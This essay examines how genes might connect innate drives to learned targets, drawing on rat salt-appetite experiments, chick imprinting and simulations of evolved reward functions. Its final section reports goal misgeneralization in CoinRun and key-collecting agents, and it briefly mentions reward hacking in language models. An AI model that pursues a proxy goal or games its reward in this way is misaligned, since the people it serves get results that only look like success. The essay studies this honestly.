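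Byrnes already favoured the trained predictor in 2020, but it had a related problem. If expecting salt were rewarding, a rat could get the reward by sitting still and imagining it. Byrnes therefore proposed rewarding increases in the expectation and penalising decreases, so that a rat would be rewarded for turning the idea into a plan and penalised for dropping it. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the 2020 post on the grounds that evolution selected for offspring and not for salt balance, but this doesn't affect the proposed mechanism. Byrnes has since marked the whole post as superseded because of its mistakes. The 2024 revision keeps the trained predictor and adds the account of incentive learning.

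#### Evidence from the brain

Dayan and Berridge cite a 1982 experiment by Wirsig and Grill, in which rats without a neocortex still changed their response to a learned salt cue when they became short of sodium. Like the nest-building by hamsters without a neocortex, this result suggests that the innate rule is in a deeper part of the brain. It also shows that the predictor can work without signals from the neocortex, at least when the cue is simple.

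Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a marker of recent neural activity, in 21 other rats. The salt lever and the sodium shortage together produced large increases in Fos in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, and in the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons. The shortage alone produced a smaller increase in parts of the nucleus accumbens and no significant increase in the ventral tegmental area. In an earlier study, neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the nucleus accumbens's output, fired more only when a salt cue and a shortage occurred together.

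One would expect this activity after a circuit has combined the cue with the need. It fits Byrnes's theory, but also any other in which the brain combines the two. Evidence more specific to Byrnes's theory would be a group of neurons that respond to the salt lever equally strongly whether or not the rat is short of sodium, and that send their output to the hypothalamus or brainstem. Silencing them during the test should stop the rats from approaching the lever without reducing their liking for salt already in their mouths.

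#### Had the rats really never been short of salt?

Byrnes also raises the possibility that the salt experiment can be explained without the special predictor. The rats may have been slightly short of sodium now and then, and some bites of their food may have tasted slightly salty. If so, they could have learned in the ordinary way that salt is good during a shortage, and the general predictor could have extended this to the lever.

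Hidden learning of this kind seems to happen. Other researchers failed to reproduce the incentive-learning result with more dilute sugar water, because their thirsty rats worked for it without having tasted it while thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine found the same, and suggested that dilute sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty. But this experience apparently didn't extend to the stronger sugar water in the original experiment. The step from faintly salty food to a solution three times as salty as seawater seems even larger, especially after at least 50 disgusting squirts of it. Byrnes considers hidden learning a less likely explanation, but worth checking.

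Changing the delay in the salt experiment would help settle both this question and the one about timing. Researchers could train some rats with salt that arrives as the lever withdraws and others with salt that arrives ten or twenty seconds later, making sure both groups learn to avoid the lever. If Byrnes is right about the special predictor, the second group should be much slower to approach the lever when they first run short of salt. If the rats were relying on a general lesson about salt from earlier in life, the delay should matter much less.

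## Goslings and chicks learning whom to follow

Genes could give rats an innate signal for salt because salt tastes much the same wherever a rat finds it. But a gosling has to stay close to one particular goose, and its genes can't contain a description of her. It must learn what she looks like soon after hatching, and it can't safely do this by following several animals to see which one protects it.

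Geese, ducks and chickens can walk soon after hatching, and they learn whom to follow through *filial imprinting*. *Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting* (Bolhuis, 1991) defines this as the process that limits a young animal's social behaviour to a particular object or class of objects. At first, a chick or duckling approaches almost anything conspicuous. It snuggles up to the object, twitters softly, and calls shrilly if the object disappears. After an hour or two, it prefers that object to others and starts to avoid unfamiliar ones. It forms this preference without needing food or warmth as a reward.

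In nature, a gosling or chick usually follows its mother or a sibling. *Attraction to Motion* (2005) describes how goslings that Lorenz hatched in an incubator attached themselves to the first moving thing they saw within 36 hours, which was Lorenz, or more exactly his boots. Newly hatched curlews would not follow a person, so Lorenz inferred that curlews have an innate picture of the right companion, while geese form theirs from experience.

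### What the chick stores

In the laboratory, researchers usually hatch chicks in darkness and then show them an artificial object, such as a rotating red box or blue cylinder lit from inside. They later let each chick choose between that object and a new one. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, reports that 15 minutes with the first object can produce a preference that lasts at least two days. An hour of training produces a preference about as strong, but it holds up better if the chick then spends time with something else.

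The chick also needs sleep to keep what it has learned. In one experiment, researchers let some chicks rest undisturbed between 5 and 11 hours after training began, and disturbed others every half hour during that period. The rested chicks later directed 85 per cent of their approaches towards the familiar object, while the disturbed chicks directed 56 per cent towards it, which is close to chance.

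A mother looks different from the front and the side, so a single stored view would not be much use. Chicks seem to get around this by briefly preferring something slightly new. After 15 minutes with a red or yellow object, they pressed a pedal to see the other colour, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) suggests that this early preference leads a chick to look at its mother from several angles. Chicks also tend to treat two sights as the same thing if they see them in quick alternation, which would help them combine the views into one hen. After more than three hours of exposure, they can tell one stuffed hen from another with similar plumage.

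### How long the learning period lasts

A *sensitive period* is a time when an experience has an unusually strong effect. Bolhuis describes a much-cited 1959 study by Eckhard Hess, in which ducklings became more likely to respond to a moving object until about 15 hours after hatching, but by 30 hours hardly any responded. In 1970, however, Smith and Nott got domestic chicks as old as ten days to start following an object that also made a sound. The two results don't directly conflict, because the species differed and sound makes an object more attractive, but they show that no single number of hours applies to imprinting in general.

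The natural end of the imprinting period is hard to find, because chicks kept away from objects can still learn about their cage, and they later approach things that resemble it. Ducklings raised in diffuse light, with no patterns to see, stayed responsive for longer. This suggests that the period ends largely because the bird has already imprinted on something and now avoids everything else.

Thyroid hormone can extend the period in which chicks can imprint, but not beyond about ten days. Chicks given an anaesthetic on the day they hatched could imprint on a stuffed hen on day eight, when untreated chicks could not.

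### Preferences before learning

A 1985 experiment showed that something other than learning about a hen draws chicks towards her. Mark Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and Gabriel Horn trained day-old chicks with either a stuffed junglefowl hen or a red box, and exposed a third group only to white light. They tested the chicks' preferences 2 or 24 hours later. Training clearly affected their preferences, by about the same amount at both times. But in all three groups, even the chicks trained with the box, the preference for the hen was stronger at 24 hours than at 2.

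Chicks kept in darkness developed the same preference, but only if they had some general stimulation, such as two hours in a running wheel. They needed this stimulation roughly 20 to 40 hours after hatching. The preference is therefore innate in the sense that chicks can acquire it without seeing a hen, but they still need some experience to develop it.

Johnson and Horn then tested which features of the hen attracted the chicks. Chicks preferred an intact hen to a box covered in small pieces of hen skin. But they had no preference between an intact hen and one whose head, wings and legs were in the wrong places, or between a whole hen and just a head and neck. They also didn't prefer a hen to a stuffed duck, or even to a stuffed polecat, though polecats eat chicks. So the innate preference seems to be for a head and neck of some kind.

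In *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) tested whether chicks that had never seen a face would be drawn to one. They kept 40 chicks from seeing any face, even covering the chicks' eyes when handling them, and on the second day offered each a choice between a photograph of a human face and a scrambled image with the same colours and mixture of coarse and fine detail. Twenty-nine chicks went to the face first and 11 to the scrambled image. Of the time the chicks spent near either picture, an average of 71 per cent was near the face. The researchers used only one pair of images, but experiments with simple drawings of faces had given similar results.

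#### Moving like an animal

Movement attracts chicks too. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) separated movement from shape by placing 13 points of light on the joints of a filmed hen and showing only the moving points. They tested 765 chicks once each, a few hours after the chicks had hatched in darkness, using about 95 chicks for each pair of animations.

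The chicks spent more time near a set of points moving like a walking hen than near the same points turning as a rigid object or drifting at random. They had no preference between the hen and a scrambled version, in which each point moved as before but from a different position. They also had no preference between the hen and a walking cat. Apparently they were responding to a kind of movement that vertebrates share, in which some points keep a fixed distance from each other while others don't.

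Finding no preference is weaker evidence than finding a clear one, because a small difference between cat and hen could go undetected. But 95 chicks is a fairly large group, and the result agrees with the one for the stuffed polecat.

#### More recent tests

*Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli* compared how chicks of three breeds responded to a stuffed hen and a scrambled one. In the first five minutes, the chicks as a whole clearly preferred the intact hen, and the breeds didn't differ significantly. Over the whole test, though, two breeds showed no clear preference. This confirms the initial attraction, but an experimenter who used only one breed and a longer test might have missed it.

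Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024), in *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, showed chicks pairs of point-light hens, either facing each other or back to back. Females with no visual experience preferred the hens that faced each other, and males had no preference. Chicks' innate preferences may therefore involve more than a rough outline of an animal, and may differ between the sexes.

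### From crude detector to learned target

These findings suggest the following procedure:

1. An innate detector responds to features that a mother normally has, such as a head or an animal's way of moving.
2. The chick approaches whatever has those features and stays near it.
3. While it is there, it learns the object's appearance, including details to which the detector doesn't respond.
4. The learned appearance comes to control the following response, and the chick avoids things that don't match it.
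5. Because the chick now stays with one object, it has little chance to learn about another.

The chick's innate detector can be crude because it only has to work for a short time, in a place where the nearest animal is probably the mother. A polecat would also trigger it, but a polecat is rarely the nearest animal when a chick hatches. Once the chick has learned to recognise one hen, the learned target can be far more exact than anything its genes specified.

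In Byrnes's account, from *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a simple image processor in the gosling's optic tectum detects something roughly like a mother and sends a teaching signal to a small predictor. Byrnes thinks a predictor of the same general kind sends the hypothalamus information about salt. The teaching signal trains the gosling's predictor to respond to whatever the gosling is looking at. When the sensitive period ends, the signal stops permanently and the predictor keeps its settings. A fixed circuit then uses the predictor's output to reward the gosling for being near its mother or planning to get there.

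Byrnes says this is a plausible sketch, not based on a deep reading of the literature. The sensitive period it gives for geese, 13 to 16 hours after hatching, is closer to the peak that Hess found in ducklings than to the full period in which birds can imprint.

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, proposes that an older part of the brain holds a simple innate circuit while a newer part learns its own representations. Early in development, the simple circuit's activity matches that of one of the learned circuits well enough for the brain to connect them. The older part then benefits as the learned circuit improves. Cannell calls this *proxy matching* and thinks it also explains how drives such as lust, fear, anger and love get connected to learned concepts. He proposes building AI systems that care about others in a similar way.

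If this is right, genes have a general way around the limit that Turner described.

### Does the detector teach the chick?

Cannell points out that a bird in an unnatural setting imprints on the wrong thing, as proxy matching predicts. But a bird that simply learned about whatever conspicuous object was nearby would make the same mistake. In Byrnes's version, the detector's signal makes the brain learn. The detector could instead just bring the chick close to a hen, and the chick would then learn by looking at her.

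The detector for heads and necks does not seem necessary for learning. Chicks readily imprint on a red box, which has neither. Bolhuis and coworkers also let the preference for hens develop fully before training the chicks, and the chicks could still learn the features of a red box. If the detector had controlled what entered memory, they should have learned little about the box.

Chicks don't learn faster from a hen, either. Bolhuis found no report of chicks or ducklings learning better from stuffed birds than from artificial objects, and in some studies they took longer to learn from stuffed birds. According to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, chicks show a stronger preference after imprinting on an object they naturally approach. But the innate preference could add to the learned one, as it did in Johnson's experiment, without improving the learning.

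A cruder detector could still help chicks learn. Van Kampen and De Vos showed chicks an object that was either red, a colour chicks like, or yellow, and then tested whether they recognised its shape. Chicks that had seen the red object had learned more about its shape, although perhaps only because they had paid more attention to it. To test the head detector directly, researchers could show chicks a coloured box with or without a hen's head on it, keep viewing time equal, and then test whether they recognise the box without the head. Better recognition after seeing the head would be evidence that the detector improves learning and doesn't just attract the chick.

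#### Separate circuits

Experiments that damage chicks' brains support the idea that the innate and learned preferences are separate. Chicks store much of what they learn about an imprinting object in a forebrain region called the IMM. According to McCabe's 2019 review, destroying this region removed learned preferences for artificial objects but only weakened preferences for a stuffed hen. The remaining preference probably came from the innate detector, which must lie at least partly outside the IMM.

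It is uncertain where in the brain the innate face detector is. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, describe neurons in a high-level part of the forebrain that responded strongly to a face-like pattern in chicks that had never seen a face, and much less when the pattern was upside down. This seems to conflict with Byrnes's view that innate detectors are in the tectum or elsewhere in the brainstem. But the forebrain neurons might be relaying the result of earlier processing, and the response began soon after the pattern appeared.

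The amygdala is another candidate. *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala* (Mayer, Rosa-Salva and colleagues, 2019) found that seeing a stuffed hen activated part of the amygdala in visually naive chicks. Byrnes counts the amygdala as part of the brain that learns from scratch, so a detector there would be a problem for the theory. Recording from the tectum and amygdala at the same time could show which responds first.

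### Changing an attachment

Ending the learning period protects the bird from later mistakes. A gosling that kept learning as easily as it did on its first day might attach itself to any animal it spent an hour near, including a dangerous one. But if a gosling first attaches itself to a pair of boots, the end of the learning period also prevents it from correcting that mistake.

Lorenz thought that imprinting was irreversible. Bolhuis reviews several experiments in which researchers replaced a chick's first object with another:

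| First object | Second object | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured ball, 3 days | Ball of another colour, 3 days | Chicks came to prefer the second ball |
| Live hen, 3 days | Another live hen, 3 days | Chicks came to prefer the second hen |
| Toy windmill, 2 days | Moving cup, 3 days | Chicks became attached to the cup |
| Live hen, 2 days | Moving cup, 3 days | Chicks did not become attached to the cup |
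| Red box | Stuffed hen | Preference shifted towards the hen |
| Stuffed hen | Red box | Preference hardly changed |

Chicks can form new attachments, but they switch more easily from a box to a hen than from a hen to a box. A chick that starts with a box still has an innate preference for hens. For a chick that starts with a hen, the innate preference and the memory both favour the hen. When both objects are hens, or both are artificial, the innate preference favours neither and the chick can switch.

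This counts against the part of Byrnes's sketch in which learning stops permanently. It also doesn't fit the idea that the learned target simply takes over from the innate detector, because the innate preference still affects the chick's choices after learning.

In these experiments, however, the chicks couldn't escape the second object. A free chick would normally avoid it, and so would never spend long enough with it to change its preference, even though its brain can still learn. A wild gosling attached to the wrong animal would probably need to lose that animal and then spend a long time near a goose, which might not tolerate the gosling.

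#### Why the first attachment can return

Chicks that switch may still remember the first object. When Cherfas and Scott repeated the experiment with coloured balls and then left the chicks alone for three days, the original preference came back. Bolhuis and Patrick Bateson trained chicks for three days with each of two objects, then gave them both objects together for another three days. The chicks returned to the first object if the two differed in colour, shape and pattern, but ended up with no clear preference if they differed only in colour.

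Bateson explained this by separating recognition from control. The chick can remember many objects, but the system that controls following has limited room, and the first object takes up much of it. That object's connections weaken when the chick doesn't use them, but they can recover. In a later network model based on this idea, imprinting itself ends the sensitive period, without a timer. The model's learning rule strengthens connections between active units and weakens inactive connections to active units. McCabe describes another model, by O'Reilly and Johnson, that also ends its own sensitive period and allows limited reversal.

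### How far proxy matching extends

Some birds don't need to learn what their companions look like. Australian brush-turkeys hatch in mounds and receive no parental care. In *Social responses without early experience*, Göth and Evans (2004) found that brush-turkey chicks gather with others of their species by responding to particular movements and to short-wavelength light from the body, largely without experience. Genes can therefore specify a fairly selective social preference if the senses can detect the right cues.

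Johnston and Gottlieb (1981), in *Development of visual species identification in ducklings*, challenged the usual assumption that imprinting explains how ducklings normally come to prefer their own species. Sound also matters, and a duckling's preference for its mother's call after hatching depends on having heard duckling calls in the egg.

Human face recognition is the best case for a similar process outside birds. Rosa Salva and colleagues showed the same kinds of images to 13 newborns between one and five days old, who spent 78 per cent of their looking time on the face. This preference for simple face patterns fades over the first months, while infants become more interested in detailed, moving faces. An innate detector could direct the baby's attention until learning takes over, but it is not clear that newborns and adults use different circuits.

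Monkeys raised without seeing faces complicate this account. Kobylkov and Vallortigara report that these monkeys didn't develop the usual face-selective areas of the cortex and showed no interest in faces. Normal monkeys looked at faces before those areas had developed, as one would expect if an innate attraction guided the learning. But the deprived monkeys should also have had an innate attraction, unless it fades without faces to look at.

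Mothers and faces are also unusually easy targets for proxy matching. They are visible to a young animal and present from the start, and a simple pattern distinguishes them from most of the surroundings. Fear of loud noises or heights might work similarly. Jealousy or love would need a chain of detectors for things like expressions and tones of voice, each reliable enough to train the next. Imprinting shows that a crude innate preference can lead an animal to a precise learned target, but it is not much evidence that innate preferences lead to abstract concepts in the same way.

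## Simulated agents with built-in rewards

Experimenters have to infer what a chick's innate detector responds to by watching which objects the chick approaches. In a computer simulation, they can read the built-in evaluator directly in the program's code. They also know what objective the agents are supposed to achieve, and they can change the simulated world and rerun it thousands of times. A simulation can show whether a proposed combination of innate and learned parts could work and how it might fail, but it can't show how real animals work.

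Most of these simulations use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring a higher score. The *reward function* is the rule that scores what happens, so it serves as the drive's evaluator. Engineers usually write it by hand, but in the simulations described here, evolution or some other search usually finds it.

### Evaluators that evolve

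In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman published a simulation in which agents learned during their lives, guided by evaluation networks that evolved. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, explain how it worked. Agents moved around a grid containing food, predators and hiding places. Each agent had two small neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs through connections of adjustable strength. The evaluation network, which was inherited and stayed the same for life, rated the agent's situation with a single number. The action network chose the agent's moves. The agent inherited a starting version of this network, which learning could change. The agent became more likely to repeat a move that raised the evaluation and less likely to repeat one that lowered it.

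Ackley and Littman let the evaluators evolve without specifying what a good one was. Agents that found enough food and avoided predators reproduced, with some mutations. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest before dying out, followed closely by those that only learned. Those that only evolved died out much sooner.

In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt this world because the original paper left out the learning rates, the exact inputs and any statistical tests. They ran each kind of population 4,000 times and stopped every run after 2,000 steps.

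| Type of agent | Average steps before the population died out or the run ended |
|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Neither, with fixed networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The rebuilt world gave the same ranking as the original for the three kinds of population that Mitchell and Forrest compare. But adding evolution to learning gained only about 60 steps, and evolution alone did worse than moving at random. The runs may have been too short for evolution to produce good evaluators. Replacing the neural networks with short lists of rules increased average survival to 1,277 steps. However, this changed both how the agents evaluated situations and how they chose actions, so it's unclear which change helped.

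#### A liking for trees

Trees protect agents from predators in this world. In the rebuilt version, an agent in a tree is invisible to carnivores but can't move until it climbs down. Ackley and Littman found populations that came to favour trees, which makes sense where carnivores are a danger. But an agent has to climb down to eat, because the plants are on the ground.

The learning rule could make a strong liking for trees dangerous. Climbing into a tree raises the agent's evaluation, so the agent learns to climb. Leaving lowers the evaluation, so it learns to stay, unless something else, such as a plant beside the tree, outweighs the loss. Selection would remove this liking only if agents had fewer offspring because of it, for example by starving before they could reproduce.

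A more flexible evaluator would favour trees when the agent was well fed and disfavour them when it was starving. Ackley and Littman's evaluation network couldn't do this, because it had only one layer. It could add a score for being in a tree to a score for having energy, but the tree score couldn't change from good to bad as the agent's energy fell. The salt-deprived rats did make this kind of switch.

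#### Evaluators that evolution stops maintaining

Ackley and Littman also looked at how the genes for approaching food changed over a long run. In early generations, the genes that made being near food feel good hardly varied between agents, while those for the starting action network varied more. Later this reversed, because agents were by then born with a tendency to approach food and no longer needed to learn it.

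Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a form of the *Baldwin effect*, in which learning keeps a population alive long enough for evolution to make the learned behaviour innate. Mitchell and Forrest cautioned that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength.

If the interpretation is right, a population could lose the evaluator it would need in a new environment. Suppose new walls blocked the direct route to food, so that the inherited way of approaching it stopped working. Early generations could learn another route because their evaluator still rewarded getting closer to food, but later generations might lack that reward. One could test this by adding the walls at different points in a run and comparing how quickly agents recovered.

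### When learning discourages mating

An evaluator can help individual agents survive and still cause the population to die out. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that had to learn to avoid poisonous plants and could choose whether to mate. The reward for each action was the energy the agent gained from it. Each parent gave a third of its energy to its child, so the agents learned not to mate.

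With evolution alone, the population lasted only about 1,000 time steps. Agents couldn't mate before that age, so evolution had hardly begun. With learning from energy added, the population lasted longer, but almost all the agents were gone after 15,000 steps. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben then gave mating a fixed positive reward, however much energy it used, and the population survived.

Energy was a good proxy for an individual's survival, but not for reproduction. Agents could not learn to correct for this, because their own lives went better without children. A direct reward for mating fixed the problem. In the experiment, learning also kept poorly adapted agents alive, which made it harder for selection to remove their genes.

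### Why the best reward differs from fitness

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) showed that rewarding agents for fitness itself can produce worse results than rewarding them for a good proxy, even when the designer can measure fitness perfectly.

They define the best reward function by what happens when an agent learns from it. An agent with reward function *r* lives in some environment and produces a life history *h*, which has a fitness *F(h)*. The best reward function is then

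*argmax over r of E[F(h)]*

which means the *r* that gives the highest average fitness across the environments the agent might be born into. Nothing in this definition requires *r* to resemble *F*.

In the first experiment, an agent lived in a six-by-six grid divided by barriers into four rooms. Food was in one corner and water in another, and the corners varied between agents. Eating stopped hunger for one step, and fitness was the number of steps the agent was not hungry. Drinking didn't add to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 10 per cent at each step, so the agent had about ten steps on average before it needed water again.

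Singh, Lewis and Barto tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Rewarding only increases in fitness did very badly. The best function in the search also took account of thirst:

| State of the agent | Hungry | Not hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | −0.05 | 1.0 |
| Not thirsty | −0.01 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent spent almost all its time in one of the two states on the left, where thirst lowered its reward by an extra 0.04 per step. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had a penalty like this, but its size mattered a lot. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst much more of the time, yet produced less fitness because they made avoiding thirst too rewarding.

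The penalty probably helps because it gives feedback sooner. An agent rewarded only for eating gets no reward when it first finds water. It has to reach the food before it becomes thirsty again, and then learn that drinking helped. With the penalty, drinking immediately raises its reward. Given unlimited time, this learning method would also find the best behaviour with a fitness reward, but 75,000 steps weren't enough.

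The same argument applies to agents with limited computing power. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a designer can make up for an agent's limitations by giving it a reward that differs from the designer's own goal. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe earlier results in which such rewards partly made up for limited computing resources.

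However, a reward chosen this way is best only for the environments used to choose it. Thirst prevented eating in all of Singh, Lewis and Barto's environments. In an environment where it didn't, the penalty for thirst would still send agents to the water for no benefit, while agents with a pure fitness reward could learn to stay with the food. The reward helps a slow learner partly because it builds in an assumption about the world, which the learner can't revise.

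*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, the later paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, argues more broadly that rewards for exploration and play, which animals seem to enjoy for their own sake, are not sharply different from rewards for things like food. They differ only in how directly the behaviour contributes to evolutionary success.

### Passing on a reward or a behaviour

Searching through every possible reward function is slow. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), Zheng, Oh and colleagues developed a faster method and used it to compare two kinds of built-in knowledge: a learned reward function, which defines what an agent aims for, and a learned *policy*, which is a rule for choosing actions.

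In this method, each agent starts life behaving at random and learns only from a built-in reward function. A second learning process adjusts this function across many lifetimes. It estimates how small changes to the function would have altered the agent's learning, then makes the changes that should increase the agent's lifetime score on the actual task. The reward function is a neural network with a memory, so the reward can depend on everything that has happened in the agent's life so far.

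One task had three objects, A, B and C. In each lifetime, A was worth a fixed amount between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward function encouraged new agents to avoid B, try A and C, and then return to whichever had been better. In another task, an agent had to find a hidden goal. Although nobody had programmed in any curiosity, the learned reward encouraged exploration only until the agent found the goal.

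Zheng and colleagues compared this approach with two that pass on a policy. MAML gives an agent a starting policy that it can quickly adjust to a new task. RL² gives it a network that adapts using a memory of what has happened during the agent's life. When the test conditions matched training, RL² did better than the learned reward because its agents could already move around. The agents with the learned reward had to learn a policy from scratch, but they eventually did about as well as RL² and better than MAML.

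The researchers then changed what the agents' actions did:

| Change | Learned reward | Learned policies |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right swapped, up and down swapped | New agents still learned the task | Both did poorly |
| Four diagonal moves added | New agents still learned the task | Could not be applied |
| A different learning algorithm | New agents still learned the task | Could not be applied |

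The reward function depended on where the agent ended up, regardless of which command had taken it there. The policies, however, had stored the commands themselves. A cichlid with a genetically fixed clockwise turn would have had the same problem with a mirror-image shell.

These tests changed the agent's available actions and how it learned, but not the objects its evaluator had to recognise, so they don't show that a learned reward would cope with the equivalent of a beer bottle or a piece of string. One further task suggests a way it could fail. The values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes (an episode is one attempt at the task), and the reward function learned to discourage choosing whichever was then worth more shortly before each swap. If the swaps stopped, it would presumably still discourage the better choice at the usual time.

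*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) shows why good performance is weak evidence that a learned reward function matches the task's true reward. The researchers used examples of expert behaviour to train reward functions to imitate the true reward. The learned rewards differed substantially from the true reward, but agents trained on either got almost the same scores in two test environments. The paper also describes a change to the environment after which the learned reward would lead an agent to score zero.

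#### Rewards that change between generations

A reward function could also change as conditions do. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2024) simulated creatures that inherit from their mother a set of reward strengths and an expectation of how much reward each source will bring. They revise both from their own experience and pass on the revised versions. The population gave up a harmful behaviour that was rewarding at first, did more of a beneficial one, and responded appropriately to new items.

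This is a better test of novelty than changing the action commands, because the world itself contained something new. But it is a poor model of innate drives. Genes don't normally pass on what a parent learned, so Bailey's creatures are more like birds with a building tradition than birds with an inherited preference. The simulation shows that revising rewards can rescue a population, but it doesn't show that ordinary natural selection would revise them as quickly.

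### Recognising a word in an unknown script

All the simulated evaluators so far receive inputs whose meaning is fixed in advance. For example, the evaluation network in the rebuilt world has one input for being in a tree. When an animal has to learn a concept, its genes can't specify in advance which input will represent it. This is called the addressing problem. *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (Pickett, Nain and colleagues, 2024) introduces it with a beaver that built a dam from household items, then tests one possible solution.

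The researchers had to build in a detector for the word "fnord" without knowing what any letter would look like. (The word comes from a series of novels in which people innately fear it.) The program receives images standing for the letters of English Wikipedia text, one at a time and without spaces. Nobody tells it which letter an image represents, or even whether two images represent the same letter. The images are handwritten letters in one version and photographs in the other, where *a* is always some picture of apples, *f* a bed and *n* a bus. The researchers also scrambled the pixels in the same way for every image, so the program couldn't use shapes.

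The program's only built-in knowledge of English is a table of how often each letter follows each other letter. For instance, the letter after *t* is *h* about 14 per cent of the time. The table is fixed before the program sees any images.

#### How letter pairs replace labels

A small neural network, the encoder, looks at an image and gives a probability for each of the 26 letters. Call *e(i, x)* its probability that image *i* is letter *x*. The table turns this into a prediction for the next image:

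*d(i+1, y) = Σₓ Bi(y | x) · e(i, x)*

Here *Bi(y | x)* is the table's probability that *y* follows *x*. The program now has two opinions about image *i+1*, one from the previous image and the table, and one from looking at the image itself. Training adjusts the encoder to make them agree by reducing this *loss*, a measure of error:

*L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log [ Σⱼ d(i, j) · e(i, j) / Σₖ e(k, j) ]*

In this formula, *n* is the number of images in the batch, *j* runs over the letters and *k* over the images. The part inside the brackets is the chance of picking out the correct image from the batch, given only the prediction *d*. Dividing by the sum over all images stops the encoder from scoring well by giving every image the same probabilities. Those probabilities would agree with some predictions fairly well, but every image would be equally likely, so the prediction would not identify any of them.

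Letter pairs work because each letter has a distinctive pattern of neighbours. Single-letter frequencies aren't enough, since *l* and *h* are almost equally common in the text. After training, a fixed detector adds up the log probabilities that the last five images were *f*, *n*, *o*, *r* and *d*, and responds if the total is above a threshold.

| Test | Handwritten letters | Photographs | Chance |
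|---|---|---|---|
| "Fnord", using letter pairs | 99.9% | 85% | 50% |
| 2,000 other strings, using letter pairs | 99% | 84% | 50% |
| "Fnord", using single-letter frequencies | 64–69% | 47–56% | 50% |
| Single letters, using letter pairs | 82% | 23% | 4% |
| Single letters, same encoder trained with labels | 82% | 33% | 4% |

With handwriting, knowledge of the letter pairs worked as well as the labels. The photographs were harder, but the detector still recognised the word fairly well, partly because it combined evidence from five images. The test of single letters also gave rare letters the same weight as common ones. In one run with photographs, the encoder had learned twelve letters, including *n*, *o*, *r* and *d* but not *f*.

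#### What the detector has to know in advance

The method depends on letter pairs being as common in the new world as in the table. Pickett and colleagues took both the table and the training text from English Wikipedia, and they leave other kinds of English and other languages to future work. If the frequencies changed enough, the encoder might match images to the wrong letters and still have a low loss, since it has no labels to correct it.

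Setting the detector's threshold also requires knowing how common its target is. Half the sequences in the main test were "fnord", so the researchers set the threshold to make the detector respond about half the time. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it wrongly responded to roughly one in a thousand other sequences. If the real word appeared only once in a million sequences, false alarms would outnumber correct detections by about a thousand to one. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but would probably miss more real cases.

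Training was also unreliable, because a single encoder usually settled on a wrong matching of images to letters that small adjustments couldn't improve. Pickett and colleagues therefore trained 64 encoders from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest loss. This selection didn't require labels, but an animal has only one brain and can't choose among many in this way.

Still, the experiment is an exception to the idea that designers must know how a system will represent a concept before they can build in a response to it. It also differs from proxy matching, in which a gosling needs a crude detector for something like a mother. This program has no detector for any letter and finds each one through its relations to the others. Genes might use such relations if the relations were simple and stable, but they probably couldn't store many. The table for 26 letters has 676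 entries, and one for 30,000 words would have 900 million. The program also only recognises its targets. Turning this recognition into a drive would require attaching a reward and letting the program act, which Pickett and colleagues suggest but did not try.

### The coin at the end of the level

Even a correct reward function doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the intended goal. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, which is normally at the far right of the level. Lauro Langosco and coworkers reported in 2022 that agents trained on such levels often ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. They ran to the end of the level instead, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

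This is called *goal misgeneralization*. An agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. It differs from the reward hacking seen in language models, where a model gets a high score in an unwanted way, because this agent scores poorly in the changed levels. The reward function had always rewarded getting the coin, but it gave the agent no reason to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, just as mayflies at ponds had little reason to distinguish water from polarised light.

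Another of the 2022 experiments is closer to the one with hungry and thirsty agents. An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so they were always worth collecting. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent kept collecting keys it couldn't use, because it had learned to treat them as valuable in themselves. Singh, Lewis and Barto's search had built in a similar reward for avoiding thirst, which would become useless in much the same way if water no longer helped an agent eat.

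Putting the coin in other places during training is the obvious remedy. Langosco and coworkers found that doing this in even a small share of levels helped a good deal. But agents are trained to raise their average score, which rare cases barely affect. If the coin is at the end in 99 levels out of 100, an agent that always runs to the end can succeed 99 per cent of the time.

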